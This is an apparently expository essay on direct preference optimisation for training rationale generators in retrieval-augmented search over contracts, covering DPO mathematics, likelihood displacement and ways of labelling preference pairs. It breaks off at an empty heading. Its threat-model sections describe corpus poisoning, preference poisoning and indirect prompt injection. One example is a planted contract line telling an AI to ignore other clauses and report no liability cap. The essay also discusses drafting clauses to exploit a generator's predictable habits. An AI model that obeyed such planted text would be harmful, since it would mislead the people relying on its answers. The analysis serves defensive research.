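# Direct preference optimisation for rationale generation, and how adversarial content can exploit what it teaches

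## Rationales, preferences and adversarial text

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next, on pairs of outputs in which one is marked as better than the other. Developers mostly use it to make chatbots more helpful, but it can also train a rationale generator, a model that writes rationales. A rationale is a short text stating why an answer holds, or what evidence to look for and why. Training leaves the generator with habits, such as looking for certain phrases or trying certain parts of a document first. An attacker can exploit these habits with adversarial content, which is text written or altered to make a system fail, in this case the system that uses the generator.

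In *Ranking Free RAG*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) asked METEORA, their system for finding evidence with DPO-tuned rationales, "Is there a cap on liability under this contract?" This question will be the example throughout. The contract is a marketing agreement between two companies, and the right answer is yes, because one clause limits one company's liability to the fees its affiliate has paid.

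### Three uses of a rationale

The survey *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (2023) defines rationales as natural-language explanations that justify a model's prediction. It distinguishes extractive rationales, which are sentences copied from the input, from abstractive ones, which the model writes. An extractive rationale for the liability question would be the clause itself. The discussion below covers only abstractive rationales, which have three uses that are easy to confuse.

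A model asked whether a contract clause caps what a company owes may reason before it answers. It writes that the clause sets a ceiling, that a ceiling is a cap, and then that the answer is yes. Researchers call this chain of thought. The model may instead answer yes first and then explain that the clause sets a ceiling. The two texts can match almost word for word, but the model produces its answer partly from the preceding text, so only reasoning that comes before the answer can change it.

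Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, measured how much reasoning written before an answer and explanations written after it help predict a model's behaviour. They took 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one passage, and asked a second model to predict the first model's answer to the follow-up question, both with and without the first model's text. Across three models of seven to eight billion parameters, the reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, and the later explanations raised it by 3 to 4.5. Some of the gain carried over to other models. Reasoning from Llama-3 added 24 points when the predictor was forecasting Llama-3 and 18 on average when it was forecasting the other two. None of the three was a tuned rationale generator, so the result only hints that written reasoning can help an outsider forecast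 what such a generator will do next.

A model may settle on an answer before it writes the reasoning for it. According to *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a linear probe can read the final answer from a model's internal activations before the model has written any reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes leading models whose reasoning justifies an answer they were already biased towards, including one that switched arguments so that it could answer No to both of two questions. Even reasoning that reflects how the model reached its answer can be wrong. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, points out that a readable explanation helps a person inspect an answer but does not verify it.

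The remaining use is the search rationale, which describes the evidence a system should find. METEORA's generator wrote three for the liability question. The first describes sections that discuss liability caps or state a maximum. The second lists phrases to search for in liability or indemnity sections, such as "shall not exceed", "limited to" and "capped at". The third suggests looking around "Dispute Resolution" and "Indemnification", where such limits commonly appear. None of the three contains an answer. The generator wrote them without being shown the contract, so they are good guesses about how lawyers generally draft contracts.

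Faithfulness is much less of a concern for a search rationale because the next component works from the rationale's text, regardless of what happened inside the model that wrote it. An auditor, or an attacker who obtains the rationale, can therefore read exactly what drove the search.

### Where the habits come from

Developers first pre-train a model to predict text from a very large collection, then adapt it. According to *WildTrace* (2026), current recipes for this adaptation combine supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

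In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. To train a rationale generator this way, somebody would have to write good search rationales for many contract questions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that imitation depends heavily on the quality of the examples, and that errors can compound when new inputs differ from the training data.

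Preference tuning trains a model on comparisons instead of example answers. Each training item is a preference pair, which contains one chosen and one rejected output for the same input. The choice may reflect human taste or, as *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) points out, an objective specific to the task. Saxena and colleagues used a task-specific objective, marking a rationale as chosen if it led to the correct evidence and as rejected if it led to the wrong evidence, without human ratings. DPO then raises the probability of chosen outputs relative to rejected ones, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

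Reinforcement learning scores a model's own outputs and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from a rule, such as a check on whether a mathematical answer is right, or from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which outputs people prefer. Training with such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It is also a form of preference tuning, so reinforcement learning and preference tuning overlap.

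Like reinforcement learning from human feedback, DPO learns from comparisons, but it works in a way closer to supervised fine-tuning. Türkoğlu explains that DPO needs no separate reward model and generates no new answers during training, so everything it learns comes from a fixed set of pairs. According to *Value Drifts* (2025), developers commonly run preference optimisation after supervised fine-tuning, for stability and better performance. A fixed set of pairs is cheap and convenient, but someone with access to the file that stores it can change what the model learns.

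### From a contract to an answer

METEORA uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it answers questions from passages fetched from a document collection. One reason to use RAG is that documents can be long, and it avoids passing all of that text to a model to find one clause. The commercial contracts in one of METEORA's test sets average about 56,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the merger agreements in another average about 351,000.

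The system first cuts each document into chunks, which are passages of fixed length. At 512 tokens per chunk, the size in METEORA's main experiments, an average contract from the first of those sets yields roughly 110 chunks. An encoder model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages with similar meanings point in similar directions. The same encoder, or a partner trained alongside it, also embeds the text used for the search.

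To compare two embeddings *u* and *v*, most systems use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator is the product of their vector lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the numerator is zero, so the similarity is also zero. A score near 1 means that the encoder places the two texts in nearly the same direction, not that either text is true or that one answers the other.

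*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard design, in which the system embeds the user's question, scores every chunk of text in the collection against it and keeps the *k* highest-scoring chunks, with *k* fixed in advance. A system built on search rationales embeds the rationales and scores the chunks against those instead. The selector is the component that decides which chunks to keep. Some systems add a verifier, a model that checks the selected chunks and discards those it judges bad. The remaining chunks go to the answering model with the question.

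The liability question shows how this can go wrong with no attacker present. Saxena and colleagues present it as a failure. They list the decisive clause as not selected, although it contains "shall not exceed", a phrase that one of the rationales had named. Cosine similarity compares embeddings rather than matching keywords, and one embedding represents a whole chunk, so a single sentence about liability may count for little in a chunk that is mostly about something else. This probably explains the miss, but it has not been established. The system answered that the contract has no clear cap, then quoted the clause that sets the cap. It is unclear how the answering model came to quote a clause that the selector had supposedly missed, so the example is best read as an illustration of the pipeline rather than a clear diagnosis of what went wrong.

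### Who can interfere, and with what

An attacker can act at several points along this path. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reviewed 135 studies and stress that an attacker need not touch the model or the visible prompt, because changing what the system reads can be enough. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attackers by what they control. Three of its positions matter here. (A fourth, direct control of the model's parameters, makes the study of habits rather beside the point.)

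An attacker may be able to write documents that the system will read. NIST calls this resource control, and using it to place false or manipulative text in the collection is corpus poisoning. This access is often easy to get. Zou and colleagues mention Wikipedia edits, fake news, malicious websites and company insiders, and they cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. In contract review, the other side often drafts the contract. Most research on attacks assumes this kind of access. Xu and colleagues count 42 of 64 attack studies that work mainly by poisoning the collection before retrieval, and 4 of 56 defence studies that mainly protect the collection.

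An attacker may instead be able to corrupt the training data, which is called preference poisoning when the data are preference pairs. NIST observes that developers may gather human feedback from large numbers of people, which gives an attacker an opportunity to corrupt it. METEORA's pairs are derived automatically from existing question-and-answer datasets, so an attacker would have to tamper with those datasets or with the procedure that labels the rationales. That is harder than editing a web page, but the effect would be broader, because a corrupted generator would affect searches of every collection it is used on.

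The third kind of attacker is the user who writes the query. Such an attack makes little sense in the liability example, because the person asking wants to know the answer. It matters more where a system holds private documents or enforces rules that the user wants to get round. Researchers often leave this attacker out. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026), a defence against poisoned documents, excludes both malicious users and poisoned training data from its threat model, so its results apply only to planted documents.

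What an attacker knows is separate from what they can change. Someone who can plant a document may have the encoder's full specification, which security researchers call a white-box setting, or may know only the system's purpose, which they call a black-box setting.

The planted text can contain false content, such as a passage stating that liability under the agreement is unlimited. It can also contain embedded instructions, such as a line telling any AI system that reads the contract to ignore the other clauses and report that there is no cap. Embedded instructions work because, as NIST explains, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. The flaw resembles the one behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. NIST calls the attack direct prompt injection when the instructions come from the user, and indirect prompt injection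 when they come from a document that a third party has altered.

The distinction matters for defence because a filter can look for commands in a contract, where they don't belong, but a fluent false clause looks much like a true one. Zou and colleagues cite earlier work that detects injected instructions with few errors. Bin Munir and colleagues instead defend against passages that "encode a false fact, not an instruction". The poisoning example in Saxena and colleagues' paper is of this kind. When asked who can see the jobs a user posts on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, the system may be given a planted passage claiming that users' posts are visible only to themselves.

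### Useful habits and predictable ones

According to Zou and colleagues, a planted passage works only if the system retrieves it and the passage then steers the answer. In the simplest version of their attack, the passage opens with a copy of the target question, which puts its embedding close to the query's, and then gives the false answer.

Search rationales change the first condition, because the selector now compares chunks with text that the generator has written and the attacker may never see. Copying the question might still work, since a rationale about liability caps is bound to resemble a question about them, but an attacker who could guess the rationale would have a better target. Saxena and colleagues credit DPO with making the generator learn effective reasoning patterns and apply them to new queries. This consistency is the reason for training the generator, but it also makes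 the generator predictable, so the central question is when someone else can exploit that. If the generator reliably looks for "shall not exceed" near a heading on indemnification, a drafter can put those words there, above a clause of the drafter's choosing. Whether that clause would outscore the genuine one and get past a verifier has to be measured, because it does not follow from the mechanism.

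## How direct preference optimisation works

A rationale generator learns its behaviour through training, which adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO and derived its loss from reinforcement learning from human feedback. The derivation shows what training does and does not control.

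### From preferences to a loss

Suppose every output *y* for an input *x* has a reward *r*(*x*, *y*), a number standing for its quality. Here *x* is the question about the liability cap, *y* is a search rationale, and the reward reflects how well the rationale leads to the right clause. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that one output beats the other:

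P(*y*₁ beats *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 2, that answer's probability is 0.88. Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference. This preference model suits human judges, who sometimes pick the worse of two answers. METEORA's labels come from an automatic check, so for rationales the model is more a convenient assumption than a description of how the labels are produced.

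Reinforcement learning from human feedback would now fit a reward model to the comparisons and train the language model to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model being trained generates *y* when given *x*, and π₀(*y* | *x*) is the same probability under the frozen reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over outputs sampled from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. (All logarithms here are natural.) The positive number β (beta) sets how strongly the model is penalised for departing from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the outputs it was trained on, and without a penalty the language model could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

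This problem has an exact solution. For one input, the quantity to maximise is the average of *r* − β log(π/π₀) over the outputs that π writes. Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the average of log[π / (π₀ e^(*r*/β))]. The denominator does not sum to 1 over all outputs, so it is not yet a probability distribution, but dividing it by its own sum, *Z*(*x*), makes it one:

πᵣ(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) · e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

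The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ πᵣ) − log *Z*(*x*). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals πᵣ, so πᵣ is the best possible model. It is the reference model with each output's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, and a smaller beta makes this scaling sharper. If one output's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, its odds against the other are multiplied by e^10, about 22,000, when beta is 0.05, and by about 1.6 when beta is 1.

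The solution is hard to use directly, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round to express the reward through the model:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[πᵣ(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

They then put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both outputs in a pair answer the same input, so both rewards contain the same β log *Z*(*x*), and the subtraction removes it. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. Writing *y*⁺ for the chosen output and *y*⁻ for the rejected one, and putting the model in training in place of πᵣ, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded preferences:

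loss = −average of log σ(β log[π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log[π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)])

The average runs over all preference pairs. The quantity β log[π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)] is the implicit reward. It replaces the separate reward model, and anyone with both the tuned model and the reference model can compute it for any text. The margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards in a pair.

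Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent every reward function, up to a shift that depends only on the input, so the substitution loses no generality in principle. In practice, it assumes that the model is flexible enough to match πᵣ exactly, as *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains. A real network trained on a finite set of pairs only approximates πᵣ, and the set contains no information about most of the texts the model could write.

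### What one update does

This example uses a beta of 0.05, one of the values Rafailov and colleagues tried and half their default, and an invented pair of rationales for the liability question. The chosen rationale directs the system to look for "shall not exceed", and the rejected one directs it to the definitions. Partway through training, the chosen rationale has a log-ratio, log(π/π₀), of +4, so the model is about 55 times as likely to write it as the reference model is. The rejected rationale has a log-ratio of −6, so the model is about 400 times less likely to write it than the reference model is.

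The gap between the log-ratios is 10, so the margin is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The modelled probability that the chosen rationale is preferred is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47. These figures are modest for such large changes in probability. Raising the modelled probability to 0.95 requires a margin of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and so a gap of about 59. Because a log-ratio adds up over all the tokens in a text, this gap can come from a much smaller change at each token. If both rationales were 50 tokens long and shared the gap equally, each token of the chosen one would need to become about 1.8 times as probable on average, and each token of the rejected one a little over half as probable.

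To lower the loss, training computes its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest, and steps the opposite way. Writing *r̂* for the implicit reward, the gradient is

∇loss = −β · average of σ(*r̂*(*x*, *y*⁻) − *r̂*(*x*, *y*⁺)) · [∇log π(*y*⁺ | *x*) − ∇log π(*y*⁻ | *x*)]

In the square bracket, one term raises the probability of the chosen output and the other lowers that of the rejected output. The factor in front weights both terms by the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong preference.

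| Gap in log-ratios | Margin | Modelled preference | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 59 | 2.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A pair that the model orders wrongly therefore gets a large weight in the gradient, while a pair that it already separates well gets about a tenth of the weight it had at the start of training. This keeps easy pairs from dominating the updates. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

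Ren (2025) explains in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that beta enters the gradient twice. It multiplies every step, but it also enlarges the margin, so the weight shrinks sooner. At a gap of 10, the product of beta and the weight is 0.019 for a beta of 0.05, 0.027 for 0.1 and only 0.003 for 0.5. With a small beta, the generator can move far from the reference model before the pairs stop having much effect on it.

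Each update also changes the model's behaviour on inputs outside the pair, because the model uses the same parameters for every input. In Ren's analysis, the effect is larger on examples that are more similar to the training example. This is how a preference learned on one contract question can carry over to the next. The derivation does not establish how far it carries over, and Rafailov and colleagues left that question open.

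### When the chosen output becomes less probable

The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected rationales, so a falling loss doesn't show that the generator is writing more of what its developers chose. Log-ratios of +4 for the chosen rationale and −6 for the rejected one give a loss of 0.47. Log-ratios of −20 and −30 give the same loss, although the chosen rationale is then nearly 500 million times less probable than under the reference model. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that DPO does not directly constrain the absolute probabilities of the two responses, or which other outputs gain the probability they lose.

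Several groups had seen chosen outputs lose probability before Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when the loss falls during training but the average log-probability of the chosen outputs ends lower than it began. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good outputs, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as outputs with the opposite meaning.

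The first experiments on displacement were kept as simple as possible, with one prompt and two one-token answers. Training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and raised the probability of other answers, including "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised the probabilities of "No" and "Never". Earlier explanations had blamed limited model capacity or interference between training examples, but neither can explain displacement when there is only one, simple training example.

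Their explanation is geometric. A language model holds a vector for each token and scores the token by comparing that vector with its internal state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "No" is (−3, 1), "Never" is (−4, −1) and "Yes" is (3, 1). Training on "No" over "Never" moves the internal state along the difference between the first two, which is (1, 2). Multiplying each token's vector by that direction gives the change in its score: −1 for "No", −6 for "Never" and +5 for "Yes". The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained most. The two negative answers share most of their meaning, and the subtraction cancels it. (The toy leaves out the changes that training also makes to the token vectors themselves.)

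For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors it uses to predict each next token. The score is *H*⁺ · *H*⁻ − ‖*H*⁺‖², where *H*⁺ is the sum of these vectors over the chosen output and *H*⁻ is the sum over the rejected one. When they trained models on groups of 512 pairs, chosen outputs lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. Edit distance, the number of wording changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the effect.

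Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models solely to refuse unsafe requests, but both models refused fewer of them after training. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For over 70% of the prompts, both outputs in the pair were refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall and raised refusals more than adding a supervised term to the loss did.

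Ren's later analysis adds a second mechanism, the squeezing effect, which comes from the downward push. Suppose a model gives four possible next words the probabilities 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and an update pushes down only the last. After one step of size 1 in Ren's equations, the probabilities are about 0.89, 0.087, 0.021 and 0.002. The most likely word has gained probability, and the two middle words have lost almost half of theirs, although the update didn't target them. If one of those two was the chosen word, the upward push has to recover that loss before it can produce a net gain. The effect is stronger when one word is already much more likely than the others and when the rejected output is already improbable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the problem to such "easy negatives", for which the DPO weight shrinks, but often not enough.

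If squeezing happens in a rationale generator, its output would become more uniform, because probability would concentrate on phrasings that were already likely under the starting model, whether or not they appear in the chosen rationales. Someone with a copy of the starting model might then guess which phrasings the tuned generator tends to use without seeing the training pairs. This is an inference from the mechanism, because none of these experiments trained a model on search rationales.

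Displacement is not inevitable. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports an argument that DPO must lower the probability of chosen outputs, based on a link between the expected log-ratio and a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. The inequality holds for the average over everything the reference model writes, but chosen outputs are only a selection from that. If the reference model gives two outputs a probability of 0.5 each, and training moves the chosen one to 0.9 and the other to 0.1, the average log-ratio is negative even though the chosen output has become more likely. Chosen outputs also became more likely in the low-scoring groups in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

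Published measurements also need careful interpretation. *ACPO* (2026) reports that when models that handle both images and text were trained with DPO, the implicit reward of chosen outputs rose, then fell to about +2, while that of rejected outputs fell to about −25. The margin therefore came almost entirely from making the rejected outputs less probable. The paper presents these results as likelihood displacement, but a positive implicit reward means that the chosen outputs were still more probable than under the reference model.

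A real fall in the chosen output's probability can be right. Viano and colleagues point out that a preference pair does not show whether both outputs are good, both are bad or one is of each kind, and that a model should forget both outputs if they are bad. METEORA's labels separate good rationales from bad ones, but the DPO loss uses only which rationale is preferred. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) studied the two halves of the update separately, one raising the chosen output's probability and the other lowering the rejected output's. It found that, late in training, the lowering half helped shape behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, which may be part of why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

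Displacement would do less harm to a rationale generator if many outputs are good. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that earlier studies found DPO tends to degrade performance in mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct and lost probability easily shifts to wrong ones. Many different rationales could lead to the same liability clause, so displacement there is more likely to be benign. But two rationales for the same question probably resemble each other, which may raise the risk. Edit distance predicted displacement poorly, so shared wording alone would not establish that risk, but developers could compute the embedding score for their pairs before training.

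A model can also rank good outputs above bad ones without being able to generate good ones. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on pairs of proposed routes through a graph, where a correct route visits every point once and returns to the start. The model's implicit reward ranked the correct route higher in 99.3% of unseen pairs, but the model generated no correct routes. Checking that a generator's implicit reward ranks held-out rationales correctly therefore tells a developer little about what the generator will write.

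### The missing worst case

Each term in the DPO loss concerns an input exactly as it stands in the training file. Training for robustness against attack often has a different form. For every input it considers a set of altered versions, finds the one with the highest loss and trains on that:

minimise the average over pairs of [the maximum over altered inputs *x*′ of loss(*x*′, *y*⁺, *y*⁻)]

DPO has no such inner maximum. Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue from this in *A-IPO* that DPO has no built-in defence against adversarial prompts, since it treats all inputs alike and has no step that could flag one as an attack. They add that a low average loss can hide failures. If 1% of inputs have a loss of 5 and the rest 0.1, the average is only about 0.15.

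Their premise is correct, and the theory of DPO supports it. Viano and colleagues cite a known guarantee that limits how far a DPO-trained model can fall short of the best achievable one. The limit tightens as the number of preference pairs grows. However, it applies to average performance over the distribution the prompts come from, and an attacker does not draw prompts from that distribution.

This argument does not show that a DPO-trained model is easy to attack. It is not specific to DPO, since supervised fine-tuning also minimises an average with no inner maximum. Wang and colleagues' own method, A-IPO, adds a module that infers what the user intends and rewards answers that match, but its objective contains no maximum over altered prompts either.

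Their experiments show how loosely robustness follows the form of the objective. They built a benchmark in which each prompt contains a genuine question and an unrelated one, such as whether elephants fly. A model succeeds if GPT-4, acting as judge, finds that it answered the first and ignored the second. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | Untuned | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | A-IPO |
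|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 17.8 | 58.0 | 66.8 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 19.4 | 58.8 | 41.1 | 71.6 |

DPO made both models far more robust than they were untuned, even though its loss has no worst-case term. It started from a reference model that supervised fine-tuning had already taught to imitate the chosen answers. Compared with that model, DPO seems to have made GPT2-Large more robust but lowered Pythia-2.8B's robustness by almost 18 points. The loss had the same form for both models, so its form cannot explain the difference.

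These figures are weak evidence of how the models would handle attacks they had not seen. The benchmark has its own training set of 5,405 pairs, in which the attack corrupts the rejected answers, and Wang and colleagues apparently trained the DPO baseline on that set. The test therefore measures how well a model learns to resist a familiar and rather clumsy attack. It shows that DPO can produce robustness, but an adaptive attacker would try a different attack.

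Results are mixed when inputs change for reasons other than an attack. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with DPO to summarise Reddit posts and then gave it news articles. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the reference ones 36% of the time, against 26% for a model trained with reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards ranked outputs less accurately than separate reward models after paraphrasing or translation, which they attribute to a reliance on particular tokens. Implicit rewards did about as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. An attacker can easily paraphrase text, so the weakness is relevant, although it concerns ranking and may not carry over to what a generator writes.

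For search rationales, adding the missing maximum would not cover a planted clause. METEORA's generator does not receive the contract as input, so the clause does not affect what it writes. The generator could write exactly the rationale its developers wanted, and the selector could still pick the clause because it matches that rationale. To cover this attack, the maximum would have to be taken over documents, which enter DPO training only through the labels.

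## How rationales are marked better or worse for training

The DPO loss doesn't define a good rationale, so what the generator learns depends on the rule for choosing between two rationales. METEORA marks a rationale as better if it leads to the correct evidence. Other developers have graded individual steps, used an automatic score, asked a stronger model to judge, or tested whether the rationale influences the answer. Most of them trained models that reason before answering, so applying lessons from their work to search rationales is an inference.

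### Grading by the final answer

The simplest rule marks a whole rationale better or worse by whether its final answer is correct. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) applied this rule to Llama-2-70B-Chat. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each training pair combined a chosen solution that had the right final number with a rejected one that had a wrong number, and nobody checked the reasoning. The researchers trained the model on ten pairs per problem, some 55,000 to 60,000 in all. The trained model then wrote the solutions for the next round and served as that round's reference model.

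Plain DPO did poorly on these pairs. The chosen solutions lost probability during training, which is the displacement described earlier. Pang and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss:

loss = DPO loss − α · log π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / |*y*⁺|

Here |*y*⁺| is the length of the chosen solution in tokens, and α, which they set to 1, balances the two terms. The added term is the loss of supervised fine-tuning, and it falls only when the chosen solution itself becomes more probable. They repeated the experiment on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

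| Test | Untuned | Supervised fine-tuning on chosen solutions | Plain DPO | DPO with added term, first round | DPO with added term, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 65.2 | 61.8 | 73.1 | 81.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 79.8 | 82.8 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| MATH | 12.5 | 16.8 | 12.4 | 17.7 | 20.8 |

Plain DPO beat supervised fine-tuning only on the science questions, but combining the two losses beat either alone in every test. This may be because, on GSM8K, supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones, whereas the combined loss raised it for the chosen solutions and lowered it for the rejected ones. Running supervised fine-tuning first and plain DPO afterwards did not have the same effect (60.3% on GSM8K), so the two terms need to act together.

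The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the added term as a fix for the gap described earlier between ranking good outputs and writing them, and lists the settings that enable the combined loss in TRL, a training library. But Pang and colleagues, whose pairs came from the model itself, say it is unclear whether the term is needed when the texts come from elsewhere.

Two rounds of training, with new pairs for the second, reached 78.0% on GSM8K, while a single round on twice as many pairs reached 74.8%. Useful pairs can run out, though. On the science questions, the number fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third because the improved model gave too few wrong answers to reject.

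The rule's main weakness is that the reasoning before a lucky guess can end up as a chosen example. Most of the science questions have four options, so a guess is right about a quarter of the time. If the untuned model either reasoned soundly or guessed, a score of 77.8% would mean sound reasoning on roughly 70% of questions and lucky guesses on another 7%, so nearly one in ten correct answers would be a lucky guess. The share of lucky guesses would be higher among the training pairs, because a question that the model always gets right produces no rejected answer and so no pair.

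Pang and colleagues acknowledge this noise and point out that accuracy rose anyway. The rise is good evidence that the rule improves answers but poor evidence about the reasoning, because the test uses the same check as the labels and would also pass lucky guesses.

### The right clause for the wrong reason

The same thing can happen in a search. Suppose a generator writes these four invented rationales for the liability question:

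| Rationale | Instruction | Finds the clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Look for wording that limits what a party can owe, such as "shall not exceed" | Yes |
| Fees | Liability means money due for services, so look for fees the affiliate has paid | Yes |
| Definitions | Look for the definition of "liability" | No |
| Insurance | Look for the insurance cover each company must carry | No |

The fees rationale is based on a misunderstanding of the question. It leads to the clause only because this contract happens to cap liability at the fees the affiliate has paid, so the two texts share a phrase. In a contract with a cap of $1 million, the same instruction would probably lead to the payment schedule.

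If rationales are labelled only by their result, both the ceiling rationale and the fees rationale count as successes. Pairing each success with each failure gives four pairs, and each of these two rationales is preferred in two of them. All pairs have the same weight at the start of training, so DPO initially pushes equally hard to make each rationale more likely. No pair compares the two directly, because they have the same label.

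Using more contracts usually corrects the mistake. Suppose that ceiling rationales find the right clause in 90% of contracts and fees rationales in 20%, independently of each other. Over 100 contracts, the ceiling rationale would be marked better about 72 times and the fees rationale about twice, and the rest would be ties. The mistake persists only if the same accident recurs across contracts. For example, if every training contract came from a template that ties the cap to fees paid, the fees rationale could succeed as often as the ceiling one, and the labels could not distinguish them. Testing on other contracts from that template would not reveal the problem either.

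### Grading single steps

A wrong solution often starts well. Rejecting all of it lowers the probability of its correct steps too, which Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, blame for DPO's small gains in mathematics. Their method compares single steps instead:

1. The model solves problems step by step, and the researchers keep the solutions with wrong final answers.
2. A person or GPT-4 finds the first wrong step, which becomes the rejected output.
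3. The model continues several times from the correct steps before it. The researchers keep the continuations that reach the right answer and take the first step of one as the chosen output.

The input for each pair is the problem together with the correct steps so far, so DPO no longer penalises those steps. With 5,000 pairs, accuracy on MATH changed as follows:

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Then DPO | Then Step-DPO |
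|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

The test has 5,000 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points from chance alone. The smaller model's results are therefore weak evidence. The larger model's 1.6-point gain over plain DPO is more convincing.

Later methods mostly change how developers find or make the bad step. Xu, Mao and colleagues, in *Full-Step-DPO*, criticise Step-DPO for ignoring every step but the first wrong one and relying on people or GPT-4 to find it. They train a model to score all the steps automatically. *Step-Controlled DPO* creates rejected solutions by introducing errors from a chosen step onward. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, which intervenes on steps to find the one that causes a failure and pairs it with a corrected version.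 *GPO* (2025) concentrates training on critical steps and reports scores 1 to 7 points higher than plain DPO in all seven of its comparisons.

Step labels still depend heavily on outcomes. In Lai and colleagues' method, the chosen step is one from which the model went on to reach the right answer, but they warn that such a step can itself be wrong and may need a further check. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) samples at least eight completions from a step and checks whether they agree with the correct final answer. This is a better test than a single completion because a model rarely reaches the right answer by luck eight times.

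However, repeated sampling would not catch the fees rationale, which works because the contract clause happens to contain the shared phrase. The phrase is there every time, so a search with that rationale would find the clause eight times out of eight.

### Scoring facts automatically

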